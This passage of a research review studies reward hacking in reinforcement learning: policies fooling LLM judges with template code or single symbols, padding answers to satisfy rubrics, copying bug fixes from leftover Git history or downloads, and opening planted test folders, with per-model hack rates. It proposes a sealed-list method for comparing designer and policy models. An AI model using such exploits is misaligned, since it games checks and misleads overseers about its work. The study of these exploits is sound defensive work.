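When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put code-like strings into its message, and the strings became more complex as training continued. In their published example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The message began normally and included a heading for the answer, but in place of the name it had a long run of nested conditions and counters, like an unfilled template. The judge accepted the message even though it never named anyone. The researchers attribute this to the code overwhelming the judge.

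They fixed the verifier by having the judge also assess the style of the text, using the same criteria for every task. In later experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking. The check probably works because it can fail any message that nobody would send to a user, without relying on a list of forbidden strings.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier in two ways, though they don't say whether this was before the exploit appeared. In automated tests, they altered correct sequences of actions and checked whether the verdict changed only when it should. They acknowledge that these tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". They also labelled 450 agent runs by hand, and the verifier's verdicts matched 98% of the labels. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct. But the runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, and a policy trained against the verifier may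 write messages that such models never would.

A current model shown the original verifier would very likely warn that an agent's text could mislead the judge. The BenchJack auditing system already checks for judges that obey instructions hidden in an answer. But that warning is much less specific than the exploit. The published message contained no instructions to the judge. To find the exploit, a designer would have had to think of submitting unfinished template code and then try it. Froger and colleagues don't report asking a model to attack the original verifier.

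### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy on ordinary answers was misleading for mathematics verifiers. Fixed rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because the answer was written in an unexpected form. The researchers therefore added a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected.

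Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a verifier raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% on a test set of rejected answers. The share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version. With the original model, the policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 58.3%, compared with 55.1% with the rules alone. The run with the fine-tuned model reached 58.1%, but its training reward suddenly jumped at about iteration 450. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o grade each saved checkpoint's answers to 1,000 problems, and these grades had not risen with the reward. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish. Its benchmark scores fell and the training collapsed.

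The researchers measured the verifier's accuracy before training but attacked it only afterwards, using 13 types of attack inspired by the exploits they had seen. The table gives the success rates for six of these types.

| Attack | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening that claims the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Explanation without an answer | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
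| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Web-page formatting | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Instructions to the judge | 5.3% | 16.1% |

An audit with these attacks would have clearly flagged the fine-tuned model, but it would also have flagged the original, which the policy did not exploit in this run. The gibberish attack worked better on the original. The attack results may not match what the policy exploited because each rate is an average over several strings, while a policy needs only one that works. Lyu and colleagues later found that the fine-tuned model accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, about twice its average for empty symbols. Chance may also have played a part, and a longer run with the original model could have ended differently.

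A designer today would probably try these strings, because Huang and colleagues made them well known. It is harder to say whether a designer in early 2025 would have tried them.

An automated search can find such strings without anyone having to guess them. *Checking the Checkers* summarises an experiment with another judge, the one that had led 5 of 10 training runs to collapse. The researchers searched the judge's own likely outputs for strings that would make it accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject those strings. In later reinforcement learning, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. Searching before reinforcement learning therefore removed exploits that policies had otherwise learned, but it did not remove every loophole. A new search found strings that the retrained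 judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The experiment covered only one combination of policy and judge.

### Rubrics under a weak and a strong verifier

Many tasks, such as answering a medical question, have no single correct answer to check against, so developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how policies exploit this reward during training.

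The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

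| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Share of new credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Share of new credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The policy also got worse on a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced the same pattern of wrong credits.

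This exploit was less surprising than the one in Gaia2, because the researchers had measured both verifiers in advance and had chosen GPT-4o-mini for its weakness. They examined 53,447 wrongly awarded credits and found three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers. The verifiers gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required point. These proportions were similar for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. Training made the errors more numerous without adding new kinds, so a designer could have found all three by checking the verifier's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did use GPT-5.4 to describe the cause of each error, but only after training, and they gave it the panel's explanations.

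They also found a sign of trouble that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric visible, then measured the probability it assigned to those same answers with the rubric hidden. While the policy is learning to follow the rubric, this probability should approach the one with the rubric visible. With the weak verifier, the gap between the two probabilities stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

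A better verifier reduces the harm from a flawed rubric but does not remove it. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier instead of GPT-4o-mini roughly halved the loss of overall quality that judges found when they rated the answers without the rubric. On medical questions, the panel members preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. As training went on, the answers grew much longer and contained more false claims.

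The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A current model that read the rubrics would probably predict padding, as Arunkumar and colleagues did for their own verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding penalties, but have tested neither. They ran each configuration only once, and the panel may share some of the verifiers' errors.

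### Solutions left in the training environment

Developers of programming agents keep finding variants of one flaw in their training tasks, which resemble those in SWE-bench. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually restore a public software project to its state before a known bug fix and ask the agent to fix the bug again. But Git, the system that records the project's history, may still hold the later versions, in which case the agent can look up the fix instead of working it out.

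*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training run in which a 9-billion-parameter model quickly learned this exploit. About 5% of attempts at step 10 used a Git command that reached past the starting version, and 99% did by step 200. Looking ahead added 0.30 to average reward. The developers fixed the problem by deleting the later history. Cutting off the network would not have helped, since the history was already on the agent's disk. The exploit was also easy to find early, because a sample of 100 attempts at step 10 would almost certainly have included it.

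According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), even the official SWE-bench environments had the flaw. The model's developers tracked the exploit during training by counting commands that indicated it.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes developers who knew from earlier research that agents could read future versions of a project, but who were not prepared for every related leak. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, their agents found other routes, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading its history. The developers then blocked any command that combined a link to a project with a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why it was blocked. They checked the attempts by hand and concluded that this had effectively eliminated the hacking.

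That rule would not stop an agent from copying a solution already on its disk outside the Git history. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that did this in early training and evaluation runs, taking the missing code from a folder of build files or from a second copy of the source. The developers removed these copies along with the later Git history. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), the policy read the history and downloaded the original source. The developers disabled Git and allowed connections only to approved services.

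All these exploits depend on the agent reaching a copy of the solution. A designer that asked where else the solution might exist could in principle have closed most of the routes at once. Some teams instead found the routes by watching agents. *One to More, More to One* (2026) first ran a pilot without restrictions and read the attempts to see how agents cheated. Its fix kept the version labels in the history leading up to the starting version, because deleting them would break some projects' builds.

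In *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent searched the environments for exploits and found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their existing clean-up had missed. This is the clearest report from a laboratory of a designer model finding loopholes before a policy did. However, some of those exploits may never have been used by any policy, and *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't report how many the search missed.

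*The Verification Horizon* (2026) relies less on preparation. Its developers also removed later history and restricted network access, but they consider this insufficient because an improving policy may find shortcuts that are hard for people to anticipate. They therefore record the commands, edits and network use in every attempt and review these records automatically. Their argument is about what people can anticipate and does not show what a designer model could find.

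A designer model given only the verifier will miss flaws elsewhere in the training system. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found such a flaw while training its Composer model, which calls tools to read files or run commands, on real use. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those attempts could never receive a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, probably because training made its other failed attempts less common but left these alone. Cursor now counts invalid calls as negative examples.

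Composer also learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on its edits. This loophole is harder to define because a question is sometimes the right response. A designer could foresee that the reward favours questions without knowing how many are too many.

### What the published record leaves out

Developers have a reason to write about an exploit that surprised them, but there is usually nothing to report when a reviewer notices the same flaw before training and fixes it. Suppose that designers find 90 of 100 loopholes in advance and policies find the other 10. If only the surprises are published, the record will contain 10 unforeseen exploits. It would look the same if there had been only 10 loopholes and designers had found none of them. The published cases therefore show that designers miss some exploits, but they can't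 show what share designers miss.

Some exploits go unreported, which makes designers look better than they are. The researchers in these cases noticed the exploits because they checked something other than the reward, such as GPT-4o's grades, a panel of judges, a success rate or the text of the attempts. Without such a check, researchers can mistake an exploit for progress and never report it. Companies may also keep embarrassing failures to themselves.

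The existing accounts are brief and easy to overlook. Gaia2's exploit takes up one paragraph of an appendix, and *Arctic-SWE*, *Maco-RL* and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* also put the details in appendices. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviewed 58 studies, concluded that there were no training studies of verifiers for agents. Most of the accounts omit whether anyone had tried to break the reward before training, so the exploits may have been surprising only because nobody had looked for them.

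Showing the old verifiers to a current model would not fully make up for these gaps. The model may have read about the exploits during its own training, so a correct answer could come from memory. A failure would be more informative, because the model would have missed the exploit despite any help from published accounts.

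## How a direct comparison could be run

In a direct test, a designer model would list the exploits it can find in a reward, and researchers would seal the list. They would then train an equally capable policy on the same reward and see which exploits it learned. Literature searches found no study that has done this, though one may exist.

Two studies come close to a direct comparison. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, but the predictions came from a formula that ranked 14 published patterns rather than from a model's own search. Liu and colleagues gave prompted and trained copies of one model the same number of attempts, but didn't tell the prompted copy to look for loopholes. A direct comparison would need to record predictions before training and use the same starting model for the prompted and trained copies.

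### The sealed list

The simplest comparison uses the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as both the designer and the policy, so both start with the same abilities.

1. Researchers choose a reward whose flaws nobody has planted or published. They also prepare a measure of true success that neither copy can see.
2. The designer receives the task, a fixed search budget and an instruction to find exploits. It can run attempts through the verifier. For each exploit it saves a working attempt, an explanation and a proposed repair.
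3. The researchers seal the list by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. They leave the reward as it is.
4. They train the other copy on the reward many times, with an ordinary prompt and a different random seed for each run.
5. Reviewers who have not seen the list identify the exploits that the policies learned.
6. The researchers open the list, and judges who don't know which side produced an exploit decide which ones match.

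The hidden measure is necessary because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the training record alone cannot show which rewarded answers are correct. The measure can be exact in a small artificial domain, like the one Arunkumar and colleagues built. For programming tasks, it could be a much larger set of tests and a reference solution. The researchers should apply it to the designer's exploits only after sealing the list, so that the measure can't guide the search.

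Even a perfect measure of results would miss an exploit that accompanies correct work. In Deng and colleagues' programming tasks, an answer can solve the problem and also replace the grader's tests with its own. They count this as a hack if the new tests pass a trivial placeholder, reject the reference solution or check less than the real tests do. A parity study would need a similar rule for deciding when a correct answer also counts as a hack.

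Sometimes a designer model describes a plausible exploit but can't make it work. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a forum proposal for having models report flawed tasks, suggests giving such a report to a second model trained to hack. Judges would then check whether that model used the reported flaw or found another. A direct comparison should count the designer's failed attempts separately, because the designer recognised the flaw but could not exploit it.

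### How many runs, and how to read them

Runs of the same training recipe can turn out quite differently. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of hacking in five others, the average error was 23.5%. More runs also reveal more exploits. If an exploit takes over in one run out of ten, there is a 12% chance that it never appears in 20 runs and a 4% chance that it never appears in 30.

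The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or about 28 GPU-hours each, so 30 similar runs would take about 830. But their models had only 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and a designer copied from such a small model may be too weak to audit any reward. A useful test would probably need a larger model and far more GPU-hours.

Reviewers also need a way to notice exploits that nobody expected, and could follow the audit in *Avalon-M1*. Every one to three days, its developers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts across 147 environments. They searched for known warning signs, such as commands that read the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which often mean that a constant answer earns credit. For the three best attempts in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did. The last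 two checks can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated.

An exploit should count as learned only if it becomes more common during training. The five-point threshold that Lyu and colleagues used would work. Their main result held for thresholds from 2.5 to 10 points, so the exact choice may not matter much.

### When two exploits count as one

The result depends heavily on how the judges decide whether two exploits match. For example, if the designer lists a lookup table for the prime-factor grader and a policy learns to write a chain of if-statements, the programs look different but use the same loophole.

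Under one workable rule, two exploits count as one if the smallest repair that blocks either of them also blocks the other and still lets honest solutions pass. Researchers can test this by running each exploit against the other's repair. For example, fresh random inputs would stop both the lookup table and the if-statements, so those count as one exploit. Vague warnings, such as a statement that the judge model can be fooled, get no credit because they don't point to a particular repair.

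The word "smallest" matters because a broader repair, such as a separate grading sandbox, can block dozens of unrelated ways to tamper with tests. A rule based on that repair would treat them all as one exploit, so the designer would get credit for all of them after finding one.

Some exploits, such as the plans in the study of regulations, exist only as text, so people or models have to judge whether two exploits match. Two human annotators in that study agreed on only 83% of the pairs they labelled, and a third annotator settled the rest. Researchers should therefore report results under both a narrow and a broad matching rule. If the designer does well only under the broad rule, it probably foresaw the general weakness but not the specific exploit.

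### Varying one advantage at a time

Starting the designer and the policy from the same checkpoint makes them equally capable at first, but they still differ in information and number of attempts. Further experiments can vary one of these at a time, as *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* did when it kept the weaker model fixed and increased the computation spent on repairs.

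| What the researchers vary | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether the designer can read the verifier | How much of its success depends on the source code |
| Whether the policy can read the verifier | Whether a well-informed policy learns exploits that the designer misses |
| The designer's search budget | Whether more searching closes the gap |
| The length of training | Whether long runs produce exploits that short ones do not |
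| The designer's capability | How strong a designer must be to match a given policy |
| The policy's capability | Whether stronger policies escape a fixed designer |

A comparison could give the designer and the trained policy the same number of attempts, the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or the same amount of computation. A training run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 responses of up to 1,536 tokens each, or at most 118 million tokens. If a designer used 50,000 tokens per attempt because it reads code and tests its ideas, 118 million tokens would allow about 2,400 attempts. Training also uses computation to update the weights, which a token count leaves out. A fair report would give all three quantities.

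Measuring the designer at several budgets would be better still. If the share of exploits it predicts keeps rising, the designer mainly needs more attempts. If the share levels off well below 100%, more attempts probably won't find the rest.

Capability needs the same care, because models with equal scores on ordinary programming tasks may differ in their ability to find exploits. EleutherAI found that Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at finding exploits when prompted to look for them. Results from one model family may therefore be weak evidence about another.

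### Four measures

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, recommends that reports on reward hacking state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for judging exploits. They should also state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole closes. With those details fixed, four measures would answer most of the parity question.

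- **Coverage** is the share of the exploits learned by the policies that the designer had listed. Complete discovery parity means coverage of 100%.
- **Precision** is the share of listed exploits that are real, meaning that the verifier accepts them and the hidden measure rejects them.
- **Lead time** is the amount of training between the sealing of the list and the onset of an exploit on it.
- **Residual harm** is the damage done by the exploits that the designer missed.

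Lead time matters only relative to how long a repair takes. If a policy starts exploiting a loophole at step 90, there is an hour and a half to fix it when each step takes a minute, but nearly four days when each step takes an hour.

Measuring residual harm requires further training. The researchers would train one group of policies on the original reward, a second after repairing every flaw on the designer's list, and a third after also repairing every flaw that the first group exploited. Suppose the policies' true success rates are 40%, 55% and 60%. The loopholes then lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, and repairing the flaws on the designer's list would prevent 15 points of that loss. The researchers could not learn this from coverage alone, because a single missed exploit may affect one task or the whole benchmark.

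### A worked example

Suppose the designer lists 20 exploits, all of them real. Across all training runs, the policies learn 15 exploits, and 12 of these are on the designer's list, so coverage is 12/15, or 80%. The other eight listed exploits don't lower the designer's precision, because they are real even though no policy used them.

The estimate of 80% is rough because it comes from only 15 learned exploits. If these were a random sample of the exploits that policies learn, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage would be 52% to 96%. A convincing result would need many rewards as well as many runs.

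The same counts give an estimate of how many loopholes exist. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. Here, the designer found 80% of the loopholes that the policies found. If it also found 80% of all loopholes, its 20 exploits imply a total of 20/0.8, or 25. In general, the estimate is the product of the two catches divided by the overlap:

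20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two sides together found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different loopholes, so about two remain that neither has seen.

The estimate of 25 is probably too low, because it assumes that every loophole is equally easy to find and that finding one by one method doesn't make finding it by the other more likely. Two copies of the same model will tend to notice the same flaws and miss the same ones. Suppose there are 40 loopholes, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. The designer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, for a total of 20. The policies find 65% and 10%, for a total of 15. The expected overlap is 11.9, close to the 12 in the example. The formula would again give about 25, but about 17 loopholes would remain unseen instead of two.

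A third searcher, such as a model from another developer or a program that alters answers at random, could expose the error. If the estimate of 25 is right, about 8% of the loopholes this searcher finds should be new. If four out of ten are new, the estimate is almost certainly too low.

Other mistakes can raise the estimate. If two of the 12 matches are wrong, the overlap falls to 10, coverage falls to 67% and the estimated total rises to 30. Including loopholes that only a reader of the source code could use can also raise the total. If the eight unused exploits are all of this kind, no policy could have found them, so they don't belong in a count of loopholes that training can reach. Removing them leaves 12 listed, 15 learned and 12 shared, for an estimated total of 15.

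### Planted loopholes

Researchers who plant the loopholes themselves don't have to estimate how many there are, and they can automatically detect when a model uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 text games. It added a simulated file system to each game and used a program between the model and the game to check every action.

The single-player games contained hidden solutions or deliberate bugs. The Wordle game, in which a player guesses a five-letter word, accepted shorter guesses and filled in the missing letters correctly. In the two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or edit a file that supplied text to the opponent. The program recorded a hack whenever a model opened a forbidden file, exploited a bug or changed the opponent's text, so no judge had to interpret what had happened.

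Roth and colleagues tested 12 models in sets of three consecutive games. On average, the models exploited a bug in 34.8% of sets, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened a hidden solution in 12.7% and edited the opponent's text in 3.8%. These rates varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of sets, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened hidden solutions in 56.3%.

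In a longer test, models played ten games of Wordle in a row. They often played several games before their first hack, then nearly always hacked again. Their weights did not change during these games, so repeated experience can lead a model to an exploit without training. This is a reason to let the designer model attempt the task many times as well as read the code.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 tasks in a command terminal. It puts the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", and file-monitoring software records any access. Five models attempted the tasks with five levels of warning. The table gives the share of runs in which a model opened or altered the planted files.

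| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of a possible information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

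The planted files were the same in every column, so the differences reflect willingness more than ability. A low hack rate doesn't show that a model failed to find the loophole. GLM-5.2 took an instruction not to read the folder's contents so literally that it reasoned running the scripts inside might still be acceptable.

A recorded access is not always a deliberate cheat. The researchers describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents should not explore the folder, but the note as printed only describes the folder's contents. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

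Planted loopholes alone cannot settle the parity question, because the people who plant them largely decide how hard they are to find. Roth and colleagues could tell the model where the solution was, bury it among other folders, or encrypt it and keep the key elsewhere. With enough such adjustments, researchers could make either the designer or the policy find the loophole first. Planted loopholes also differ from the ones the parity question is about, which nobody foresaw.

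*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* calls its detection method "sound but not complete" because every access it records is genuine, but it misses exploits of other flaws. If every access counts as a hack, its overall rate of 16.4% is therefore a lower bound on the actual rate of hacking. The supply of planted loopholes is also limited, and it ran out in the study of regulations.

Planted flaws would still be useful in a sealed-list study. If the designer finds nine out of ten planted flaws but only half of the loopholes the policies learn to exploit, its success on planted flaws overstates how well it predicts those loopholes. Planted flaws would also help check how thoroughly the designer searched.

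### What could distort the result

A designer model may remember an exploit instead of working it out. Later models may have trained on the successful hacks that Bercovich and colleagues released. A remembered exploit is as useful to engineers as a new one, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would find loopholes in unfamiliar rewards. Researchers could build verifiers after the model's training cutoff and report coverage separately for exploits with and without a published precedent.

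The starting checkpoint's training data may also contain exploits. Rajan ran 873 of the solutions used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report described. A policy that starts from such a model may learn those errors sooner than one whose starting model was trained on fewer of them.

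A designer model that makes little effort to find loopholes can look unable to find them, so the wording of the request needs testing. In the study of regulations, models often refused when asked directly for a loophole, and they refused much more often when the case used realistic institutional language than when the same loophole appeared in an invented world. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of instructions that could be adapted for this test. The most permissive is a request to hack because this helps test the environments, and the strictest associates hacking with dangerously misaligned AI. If a designer reports an obvious planted flaw under one wording but omits it under another, the omission is not evidence that it cannot detect the flaw.

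Training runs tend to show only the first exploit that takes over, because once it fills most of the responses, the others have little chance to spread. In the 33 main runs where Lyu and colleagues had seeded exploits, exploits took over only 14 times, across 12 runs. Policies could therefore need a very large number of runs to learn 15 different exploits, as in the worked example. Researchers can instead block each exploit after it takes over and train again, as Lyu and colleagues did in two of their repair runs. But blocking changes the reward, so the exploits found this way should have their own coverage figure.

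Some runs may contain little or no hacking, as in EleutherAI's training experiments with ordinary prompts. If the policies learn no exploits, coverage is undefined, and the researchers need to know whether the reward was hard to exploit or the training was too short. Lyu and colleagues checked this with a judge built to accept any answer written outside the usual answer box. The policy began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses, which showed that their setup could detect an easy enough exploit.

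Repairs complicate the measurement of residual harm, because a repair can create a new flaw or reject honest work. If a policy exploits the repaired reward, the researchers should run the same exploit on the original verifier. If it works there too, the designer missed it. If it works only on the repaired version, the repair created the flaw, and the exploit counts against the repair, not the sealed list. The repaired verifier is then effectively a new reward, so testing fairly whether the designer can foresee its flaws requires a new list and new training runs.
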